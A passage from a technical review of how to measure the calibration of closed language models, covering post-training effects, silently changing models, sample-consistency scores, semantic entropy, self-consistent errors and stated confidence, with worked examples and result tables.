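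Versions of a model from different stages of training would help show what causes miscalibration. Lyu and colleagues found that the best way to turn repeated answers into a confidence score was different for Codex than for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They suspected that RLHF caused the difference, since only the two later models had undergone it. They couldn't test this because they had no pair of models that differed only in RLHF.

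OpenAI could compare GPT-4 before and after post-training, and its calibration plots show the damage mentioned earlier. The plots are direct evidence about a closed model, but they cover only part of one multiple-choice test and show only the combined effect of post-training. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison or separate the effect of RLHF from that of the other post-training steps. Three years later, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites OpenAI's report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration.

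The open models in Lyu and colleagues' study include one before-and-after pair, Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version. With the share of agreeing answers used as confidence, the Brier score rose from 0.183 to 0.216 after instruction tuning. But average accuracy also fell, from about 65% to 58%. If each model's average accuracy had been used as its confidence in every answer, the Brier score would have risen from roughly 0.229 to 0.243, so lower accuracy could explain a little under half of the increase. The pair also provides little evidence about RLHF. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) notes that Mistral's developers describe a later version of the instruction-tuned model as trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and without RLHF.

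Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, report that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's log-probabilities on three sets of factual questions. But "RLHF" in such comparisons often covers all the training between the base model and the chat model. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) makes this point about its own comparison of Meta's models. Meta combines RLHF with instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on output formats, and does not release the versions in between. Base models also don't reliably follow chat instructions, so that study had to ask its questions differently in this comparison than in its main experiments.

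*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that the Llama 2 chat model also differs from the base model in that its answers depend more on how a question is worded. A researcher who tests a chat model with only one wording may therefore get a misleading estimate of its confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This fits their theory. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of objective as pretraining, which penalises badly assigned probabilities. DPO rewards a preference for one answer over another, which does not require the probabilities to match how often answers are correct.

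Even so, supervised fine-tuning may be harmful. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measures how far OLMo-2's answers are from a distribution the user requested, at each stage of the model's published training process. A distance of 0 is a perfect match. If the user asked for heads and tails equally often and the model gave heads 74% of the time, the distance would be 0.24. The base model averaged 0.236. The average rose to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage therefore changed how the model spreads its answers, which is what sample consistency measures, but the test does not measure calibration because no answer is right or wrong.

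So Lyu and colleagues' suspicion is plausible, at least for training on preferences. It does not always hold, since the Qwen3 models described earlier were better calibrated after post-training. A user of a closed model has to measure the calibration of the version on sale and usually cannot determine its cause.

### Retired and changing models

Anyone who keeps a copy of an open model can repeat an experiment years later. With a closed model, this is possible only while the provider offers the same version. Codex was already unavailable when Lyu and colleagues published their results, and Claude 1, which Tian and colleagues tested, has since been deprecated.

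Lyu and colleagues kept all the models' outputs, including 40 sampled answers to each question for each of five prompting styles. Other researchers can still use these to check the scores, try a new measure of agreement or group the answers differently when calculating the ECE, but they can't try a new question, prompt or temperature on Codex. Reusing the outputs also saves time and money, since collecting the GPT-4 answers alone took almost 14 days and cost about $7,900.

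A provider can also change a model without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes, including further training, a new system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. Any of these could alter the model's confidence.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looks for such changes by repeatedly requesting the log-probabilities of a single token. Its researchers checked 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. They asked two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, about suspected changes. Both declined to give details, but Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

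Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open models that providers were running for customers. Researchers can therefore be sure that an open model stays the same only if they download the weights and run it themselves, or have some other way to verify what the provider is running. These counts don't show that closed models are more stable, because the method needs log-probabilities and cannot monitor a closed model that returns none.

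Where log-probabilities are available, this monitoring costs an estimated 14 cents a year for each service. Without them, a user can periodically repeat a fixed set of questions, but small changes are hard to detect this way. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 80%, two independent runs of an unchanged model could easily differ by up to 8 percentage points. Comparing the runs question by question is more sensitive.

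A calibration study of a closed model should therefore record enough for others to reanalyse it after the model has changed or disappeared:

- **The exact model identifier and the dates of the first and last request.** Lyu and colleagues give gpt-4-0613, which names a particular version, while a general name such as gpt-3.5-turbo can refer to a different version later. Their experiments ran for about four months, long enough for a service to change in the middle.
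- **All prompts and settings**, including defaults, the number of samples and the length limit. Tian and colleagues used each provider's default sampling settings, and these differed: top_p was 1.0 for the GPT models and 0.7 for Claude.
- **Every raw output, including those left out of the analysis.** Michael and colleagues dropped answers they could not read and then kept only questions that every model had answered successfully. This cut one set of law school admission questions from 230 to 86.
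- **The method of grading.** Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to decide whether an answer matched the correct one, so the grader was itself a closed model that could change. Its outputs need saving as well.

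## Estimating confidence from repeated answers

Sample consistency uses only a model's text output, so anyone can apply it to a closed model. It estimates how often the model would give each answer, which may not match how often the answers are right.

### The procedure and three scores

The procedure has five steps:

1. Send the same question n times, at a temperature above zero so that the answers can differ.
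2. Extract the final answer from each reply, for example the number after "The answer is".
3. Group equivalent answers, such as "72" and "72.0".
4. Take the most frequent answer as the model's answer.
5. Compute a confidence score from the sizes of the groups.

Lyu and colleagues compare three scores for the last step. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of the distinct answers, from largest to smallest, and let k be the number of distinct answers. Then

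Agreement = p₁

Entropy score = 1 − (−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k

FSD = p₁ − p₂

Agreement is the share of answers that match the most frequent one. Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread. Its maximum for k distinct answers is log k, so the entropy score runs from 0 for an even spread towards 1 for a very uneven one. First-second distance (FSD) is the difference in share between the most frequent answer and the second most frequent.

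Suppose 20 answers split 12/6/2. Agreement is 12/20 = 0.60, and FSD is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The entropy is 0.898 and log 3 is 1.099, so the entropy score is 1 − 0.898/1.099 = 0.18. Because the three scores differ, at most one of them can equal the probability that the most common answer is right.

| Split of the answers | Agreement | Entropy score | FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12/6/2 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
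| 12/8 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 12, and eight different single answers | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 20/20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 20/19/1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 20 identical answers | 1 | undefined | 1 |

Agreement is the same in the first three rows because it depends only on how common the leading answer is. FSD also depends on how common the second most frequent answer is.

The entropy score has two faults. If all the answers agree, k is 1 and log k is 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. Software has to handle this case separately, and 1 is the natural score to assign. The score can also rise when the answers become more varied. A 20/20 split scores 0, but if one of those 40 answers changes to a third option, the score rises to 0.28. The change increases the entropy only slightly, but it raises the maximum possible entropy from log 2 to log 3.

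On yes-or-no questions, all three scores rank the answers in the same order, so they have the same AUROC and differ only in calibration. An 80/20 split gives an agreement of 0.80, an FSD of 0.60 and an entropy score of 0.28. A 50/50 split gives an FSD and an entropy score of 0. Read as a probability, 0 would mean that the answer is certainly wrong, but a random guess would be right half the time.

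### Sampling error and temperature

Measured agreement estimates the share an answer would have if the user repeated the question forever. If that true share is p, the standard error with n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6, it is 0.22 with 5 samples, 0.11 with 20 and 0.08 with 40. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies this slow improvement as a main weakness of the method when samples are few. Even unanimous samples can overstate the true share. A model that gives its most common answer 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving it 20 times in a row.

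Choosing the most frequent answer also biases the estimate upwards. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often. In any five samples, one of them must appear at least three times, and the average agreement is 0.69 instead of 0.50. With 40 samples it is still 0.56. A user can avoid this bias by choosing the answer in advance, for example by taking one reply at temperature zero, and then counting how many separate samples match it.

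Temperature changes the true share itself. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.4 changes the split to about 73/27. Agreement rises by 13 points although the model has not changed. A long reply involves many such choices between tokens, so no simple formula gives the effect on its final answer. Lyu and colleagues used only 0.4 and left other temperatures to future work. Later studies used values of up to 1, so their agreement figures are not directly comparable with those of Lyu and colleagues. Users of recent models that accept no custom temperature have to work with the provider's setting.

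### Results for Codex, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4

Lyu and colleagues tested the three closed models on nine datasets. Four contain math word problems, and three contain questions that take several steps to answer. The other two are CLUTRR, a set of questions about how two people in a short story are related, and a set of planning tasks for a kitchen robot.

They used five prompting styles. In one, the model gave only the answer. In the others, it first wrote out its reasoning as ordinary text, a series of subquestions, a program, or a mixture of subquestions and code. For each question and style, they sampled 40 answers at a temperature of 0.4.

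The table shows Brier scores averaged over all datasets and styles. The last row shows the score that would result from using the model's average accuracy as the confidence for every answer. It is calculated from the accuracies that Lyu and colleagues report.

| | Codex | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.151 | 0.221 | 0.119 |
| Entropy score | 0.175 | 0.205 | 0.116 |
| FSD | 0.159 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
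| Stated confidence, as a phrase | 0.249 | 0.271 | 0.154 |
| Stated confidence, as a percentage | 0.249 | 0.273 | 0.181 |
| Average token probability | 0.209 | – | – |
| P(True), no examples | 0.188 | – | – |
| P(True), eight examples | 0.179 | – | – |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.186 | 0.193 | 0.120 |

All three consistency scores beat stated confidence for every model. For Codex, agreement and FSD also significantly beat the methods that use token probabilities.

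The constant in the last row is a harder baseline to beat. GPT-4's consistency scores are only slightly better than it, and GPT-3.5-turbo's are worse, which shows that the raw scores of these two models were poor estimates of the probability of being right. A constant still can't replace the scores, because it requires labelled answers and cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

Consistency separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Lyu and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to choose a threshold for each method, then classified answers above the threshold as right and the rest as wrong. They compared the methods by macro-F1, a measure of classification quality that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the consistency scores had more than twice the macro-F1 of stated confidence. On CLUTRR,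 the advantage nearly disappeared for GPT-3.5-turbo.

Consistency did not win on every dataset. If we compare the best consistency score with the best alternative in each of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, the alternative wins four times:

| | Best consistency score | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.376 | 0.329 (stated confidence) |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4 | 0.205 | 0.195 (stated confidence) |
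| CLUTRR, Codex | 0.288 | 0.232 (P(True)) |
| CLUTRR, GPT-4 | 0.392 | 0.386 (stated confidence) |

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The margins for GPT-4 are small. On CLUTRR, every consistency score of every closed model had a Brier score worse than 0.25, the result of assigning 0.5 to every answer. GPT-4's agreement score had an ECE of 0.454 on CLUTRR, which suggests that the model often gave the same wrong relationship in nearly all of its repeated answers to a question.

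Written reasoning significantly improved the Brier scores of all three models. Higher accuracy explains part of this gain. Codex was right 57.1% of the time when it gave only an answer and 83.4% of the time when it mixed subquestions and code. If its confidence in every answer equaled its accuracy with each method, that change alone would lower its Brier score from 0.245 to 0.138.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) reports that asking OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to write out its reasoning on hard science questions raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 52% to 58% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.30 to 0.22. Agreement between answers also became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but this improvement was borderline.

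### How many samples to buy

How many samples to draw depends mostly on cost. In Lyu and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, calibration improved noticeably with as few as 3 to 5 samples and levelled off after 15 to 20.

GPT-3.5-turbo's answers cost $1,059 in total. GPT-4's cost about $7,900 for 200 answers to each of nearly 9,800 questions, or 61 to 99 cents per question. Drawing five answers to each question in a single prompting style would have cost at least $200 in total, and probably more, because the price of reading the prompt does not fall with the number of answers.

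Users can save money by stopping early when the first answers agree. Ding simulated such a rule on stored answers and found that it used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) proposes another way to save money. It checks whether pairs of answers agree on each of many unlabelled questions and pools the results to learn how a cheaper score relates to agreement, so it doesn't need a precise estimate for every question.

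### Choosing among the scores

Lyu and colleagues recommend FSD as the default because it was best or close to best for most models. Agreement was better than FSD for Codex, and FSD and the entropy score were almost equal for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

Another test of GPT-3.5-turbo, also at a temperature of 0.4, had the opposite result. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mirror-Consistency*, drew 20 answers per question. Agreement had a lower ECE than FSD on GSM8K (0.081 against 0.170) and on SVAMP, another set of word problems (0.044 against 0.127). For Alibaba's Qwen-turbo, FSD was slightly better on both datasets.

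This can happen because FSD can never be higher than agreement, so using it lowers the confidence whenever there is a second answer. This helps when agreement is too high but does harm when agreement is about right. Which case applies depends on the model, the prompt and the questions, so choosing between the scores requires testing them on labelled answers. Without labels, agreement is the easiest score to interpret, but it is likely to be too high on hard questions.

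Huang and colleagues also changed the sampling. Whenever a new answer differs from the current majority, their method prompts the model to compare the two and list points to check in later attempts. With 19 calls, this cut the ECE of GPT-3.5-turbo's agreement on GSM8K from 0.081 to 0.039, but hardly changed it on SVAMP. The calls must run one after another, and the answers are no longer independent, so the formula for the standard error does not apply.

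### Grouping free text by meaning

Counting matching answers is easy when each answer is a number or a letter, but with free text the user first has to group different wordings of the same answer.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Two answers usually count as having the same meaning if each implies the other, which a second, smaller language model can judge. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), for example, groups two answers together if a model named DeBERTa gives each implication a probability above 0.5. Requiring implication in both directions keeps "Paris" apart from "a city in France", since "Paris" implies "a city in France" but not the reverse.

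The original method weights the groups by token probabilities. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a version that closed models allow, in which the probability of a group is its share of the samples:

Semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

where the sum runs over the groups C. Suppose seven of ten answers mean Canberra, in various wordings, and three mean Sydney. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3) = 0.61. If the software treated every wording as a separate answer, and all ten were different, the result would be 2.30.

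Semantic entropy avoids both faults of Lyu and colleagues' entropy score because it does not divide by log k. Unanimous answers give 0, and changing a 20/20 split to 20/19/1 raises the uncertainty from 0.69 to 0.79, as it should. However, the result can exceed 1, and higher values mean less confidence. It can rank answers directly, but a user who wants a probability has to fit a function on labelled answers or use the share of the largest group instead.

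Confidence comes out too low if the software separates answers that mean the same thing, and too high if it groups answers that mean different things. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic groupings of GPT-4o-mini's answers with groupings by people. The two methods agreed on whether answers belonged together for roughly 80% to 90% of pairs. Users should check a sample of the groups by hand, especially for long answers, which may agree on one claim and differ on another.

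There is some evidence that the method works on a newer closed model. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) draws ten answers per question from GPT-5.2 on two sets of factual questions. Semantic entropy selected which answers to keep noticeably better than confidence stated in words did. But the review's general procedure uses token probabilities to weight the groups of answers, so the result may not carry over to models that return only text.

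### Grouping programs by behaviour

Researchers compare sampled programs by what they do when run, because programs that look completely different can do the same thing, and changing one character can change what a program does. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) points out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave identically, so the comparison has to rely on a limited set of test inputs.

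*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) describes a procedure that generates n programs and m test inputs with a model, runs every program on every input in an isolated environment, and groups programs whose outputs all match. If the largest group contains at least a chosen share of the programs, the procedure returns a program from that group. Otherwise it returns none. This takes n + m requests to the model and n × m program runs, but the runs take little compute compared with the requests.

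The test inputs don't need known correct outputs, which makes the method useful for new tasks. Suppose a model writes ten programs to calculate an average, and they differ only on an empty list, where six return 0 and four crash. Agreement is 0.6 if the test inputs include an empty list. Otherwise, all ten programs fall into one group and agreement is 1. Too few test inputs therefore make the confidence too high. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) treats a crash as an outcome, labelled by the type of error, and also measures how far apart the groups are. Exact grouping ignores this distance, so two programs that differ on one input out of a hundred count as just as different as two that never agree.

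*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses symbolic execution to group programs. Symbolic execution analyses a program with symbols instead of specific input values, which can reveal differences that a few test inputs would miss.

Some studies use "consistency" differently. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) defines it as the share of 20 sampled programs that pass a set of security or functional tests. This is the model's measured success rate on the task, so it cannot estimate confidence on a new task that has no tests to identify correct programs.

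### A test on legal questions

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran a large test of sampling on factual questions about US federal court cases, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the majority opinion. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the open model Llama 2. For each question, they took a model's answer at temperature 0, drew ten more at temperature 1, and used the share of those ten that matched the original answer as the model's confidence.

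| | ECE, all tasks with known answers | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.035 |

GPT-4 gave the fewest wrong answers, but its confidence was less well calibrated than that of GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. All four models were overconfident. Rescaling the scores removed most of the calibration error for GPT-4 and Llama 2, about half of it for GPT-3.5 and little of it for PaLM 2. Rescaled scores can have a low ECE and still not be useful. Llama 2's all lie between 0 and 0.3, so a user could accept hardly any answers based on them.

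How well agreement measures confidence depends on the task. When Dahl and colleagues asked PaLM 2 for the citations of appeals court cases without giving it examples, almost every answer was wrong, yet the ECE was only 0.004. The repeated answers hardly ever matched, so the confidence was correctly close to zero. When they asked GPT-4 who wrote Supreme Court opinions, only 20% of its answers were right and the ECE was 0.443. Because the errors were in the direction of overconfidence, this implies an average confidence of about 0.64. Dahl and colleagues attribute errors like this to a tendency to name the most prominent candidates too often, and a model that always names a famous judge will give matching answers even when it does not know who wrote the opinion.

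For harder tasks without an answer key, Dahl and colleagues drew two answers and had GPT-4 judge whether they contradicted each other. This approach is sound because contradictory answers can't both be right, and it doesn't assume that matching answers are correct. When asked for the core legal question in a Supreme Court case, GPT-4 gave contradictory answers in 57% of cases. Dahl and colleagues treat this as a minimum error rate, but a contradiction guarantees only that at least one of the two answers is wrong, so the minimum error rate for single answers is half as high, about 29%.

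### Models that repeat their mistakes

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that sampling misses. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it at temperature zero and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning. They tested nine open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models improve, sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

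Tan and colleagues then measured how well semantic entropy separates errors from correct answers in four models. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The definition almost guarantees the low figures, because an error counts as self-consistent only if the samples agree, and correct answers can't agree more than that. The poor results of other signals are more informative. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch a model that is consistently wrong, but the AUROC of token probabilities on such errors was only 0.46 to 0.63 in Tan and colleagues' tests. P(True) did somewhat better, at 0.53 to 0.75.

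Ding's study shows how common the problem can be in closed models. In a graduate course, 53 participants sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, which do not reason before answering unless asked. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each.

| | Average agreement | Majority answer right | ECE | Wrong when agreement is at least 0.8 |
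|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, written reasoning | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 48% |

The largest model was the most consistent and had the worst ECE. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong almost half the time. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions using known model versions and again found an ECE of 0.41 for gpt-4.1. Some of the apparent errors may be due to the benchmark, since a few questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key.

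Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and gpt-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though these drops are uncertain because there were only 48 questions. The majority answer had the same content in every order for 35% of gpt-4.1-mini's questions and 56% of gpt-4.1's. Users can shuffle the options before each sample and count answers by content instead of by letter, so that a preference for a particular position shows up as disagreement.

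### Reasoning models

Reasoning might help, since a model that works through a problem can catch some of its own mistakes. Isolating the effect requires comparing the same model with reasoning on and off. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, describes an earlier attempt on a hosted model that failed because the provider accepted the setting but ignored it. Althoubi therefore used two sizes of the open model Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched off without changing the weights, and drew eight answers per problem on five benchmarks.

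Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, the collision index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Six wrong answers that split 5/1 have an index of 0.67, while a 2/2/2 split has an index of 0.20.

| Collision index | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics), 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 |
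| MATH-500, 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 |

The index rose with reasoning in all ten combinations of benchmark and model size. This might be because the model solves the easier problems when it reasons, which leaves a different set of errors, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The index still rose in all nine combinations that had enough problems left.

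Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which most answers were wrong, from an average of 37% to 14%. These effects work against each other for calibration, because there are fewer wrong answers but the remaining ones are more likely to look confident. Agreement is still informative overall. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* reports that agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but notes that it is not itself a probability of being correct.

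The best direct evidence on closed reasoning models is a small test in Ding's study. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason internally even when asked for a direct answer, each answered 48 GPQA questions ten times. Opus had an average agreement of 0.94, but its majority answer was right only 58% of the time, and its ECE was 0.35. Sonnet was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.24. The models' accuracy differed by about two questions, which is too few to show that Sonnet is better, but the gap between Opus's agreement and its accuracy is much too large to be chance.

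### Asking a second model

If different models make different mistakes, a second model could expose errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the repeated errors of two open models. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Ding found much more overlap between closed models. gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions that both got wrong. Their preferences for certain letters would have produced a match only 38% of the time. The two studies count different things, since Ding counts only questions that both models missed, each with just three wrong options. Ding's questions were also much harder than Tan and colleagues' trivia and school science questions. A second model's agreement is therefore stronger evidence that an answer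 is correct on open-ended factual questions than on hard multiple-choice tests.

Tan and colleagues also propose feeding the first model's answer to the second model and training a probe on the second model's internal states, using labelled examples, to predict whether the answer is right. Only the second model has to be open, so this could work for answers from a closed model, although they tested it only on open ones. On self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Llama3.1-70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself. Even a probe on a 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.81.

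## Asking the model how confident it is

A user can ask a question once and have the model state its confidence, rather than repeating the question 20 times. This works through any interface that returns text. But the stated confidence is also generated text, and a model may write "95%" simply because people often do. Users therefore have to test the number on questions with known answers, as they would any other score.

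### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

The early evidence that a model could state its confidence accurately came from fine-tuning. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. Their questions came from CalibratedMath, a set of 21 arithmetic tasks they created for the purpose. GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses in arithmetic are very different from people's, so it could not become calibrated by copying how people express confidence.

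Each training example needed a confidence for the model to imitate. Lin and colleagues split the tasks into subtasks, for example by the number of digits, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on each. If GPT-3 got 30% of a subtask right, they labelled every answer in it "30%", right or wrong. They acknowledge that such a label can be poor for an individual question. For example, 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low confidence label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

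They trained the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on multiplication and division questions and on questions with several acceptable answers, such as any prime number below 208. The table shows Brier scores, and the constant in the last row worked best on the training questions.

| | Several acceptable answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.155 |
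| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Token probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was by far the best on questions with several acceptable answers. The token probability of any one answer to these questions is too low, because the acceptable answers split the total. Stated confidence was also too low on them. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these questions and only 21% on the training questions, so it had learned to state lower confidence than its accuracy justified. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did slightly worse than the constant.

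Users who cannot fine-tune a model can put labelled examples in the prompt. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 with 50 examples was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning. But they averaged over the possible confidence values, which requires the token probability of each value.

### Ways of asking

Chat models follow instructions, so later studies simply asked for a confidence, without training or examples. The results depend on how the user asks.

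The model can state its confidence as a number or choose a phrase from a list, such as "Likely" or "Almost certain". To measure the calibration of phrases, researchers must first assign each one a numerical value. Tian and colleagues took the values from a survey of 123 people, while Lyu and colleagues assigned fixed values from 5% to 95%. Neither format is always better. When GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether sentences about sport were plausible, Lyu and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.326 with phrases and 0.151 with percentages. On planning tasks for a kitchen robot, phrases did better, at 0.267 against 0.341.

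The user can ask the model to state its confidence in the same reply as the answer or in a second turn. The user can also ask for several guesses, each with its own probability. Tian and colleagues borrowed this idea from psychology, where researchers have found that people become less overconfident after considering other answers.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) tests two further formats. In self-probing, the user opens a new session, gives the model the question and the proposed answer, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. In the multi-step format, the model states a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and the user multiplies them. Five steps at 95% give 77% and ten give 60%, so a longer solution gets a lower score even if it is just as likely to be right.

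Asking in a new session may help because models tend to state more confidence in answers that appear to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) showed six open models the same answers to MMLU questions, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence given as a percentage was on average 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, and confidence given in phrases was 27 points higher. For percentages, the effect ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

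Putting the answer in the user's message also improved calibration, but the test favoured this result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost any change that lowered the model's confidence would have improved calibration. The benefit could be smaller for the answers a model chooses itself.

Whichever format a user chooses, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests checking that the confidence stays the same when the prompt is reworded and changes when the answer means something different.

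### Stated confidence compared with ten samples

Tian and colleagues compared many of these formats on short factual questions. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The table shows the ECE for some of their methods.

| | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
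| **GPT-3.5-turbo** | | | |
| "Model probability", from ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess, same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses, same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrase, same reply | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| One guess, second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning and one guess, second turn | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| **GPT-4** | | | |
| "Model probability", from ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
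| One guess, same reply | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses, same reply | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, same reply | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |

(The paper describes its ECE as using squared gaps, whereas the usual definition uses absolute gaps, so these figures may not be comparable with those from other studies.)

For both models, confidence stated in the same reply as the answer had a lower ECE than the "model probability" on all three datasets. Asking for four guesses helped most on SciQ and TruthfulQA.

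Tian and colleagues estimated the "model probabilities" in this comparison from agreement among ten samples, because most of the chat models did not reveal token probabilities. Their result therefore shows that stated confidence can be better calibrated than agreement among samples, but it does not compare stated confidence with token probabilities.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate, but sampling error probably explains little of the difference, because Tian and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they used 20 with GPT-3.5-turbo. They also tried a text-only version of P(True), asking GPT-3.5-turbo repeatedly whether an answer was true and counting the replies. This did worse than agreement on every set.

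The advantage of stated confidence over sampling was less clear for choosing which answers to accept. Tian and colleagues measured this by plotting accuracy against the share of questions answered, starting with the most confident answers, and taking the area under the curve. Unlike AUROC, this area also depends on the model's overall accuracy. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, it was 0.950 with sampling and 0.937 with one stated guess. On SciQ, it was 0.820 with sampling and 0.843 with one stated guess. The only large difference was on TruthfulQA, where sampling scored 0.462 and one stated guess scored 0.622.

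This may be because a model can repeat a misconception in every sample and still state lower confidence in it. GPT-4 did use much less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets. Stated confidence could catch some repeated errors that sampling misses. However, even with four guesses, GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA was about 0.2.

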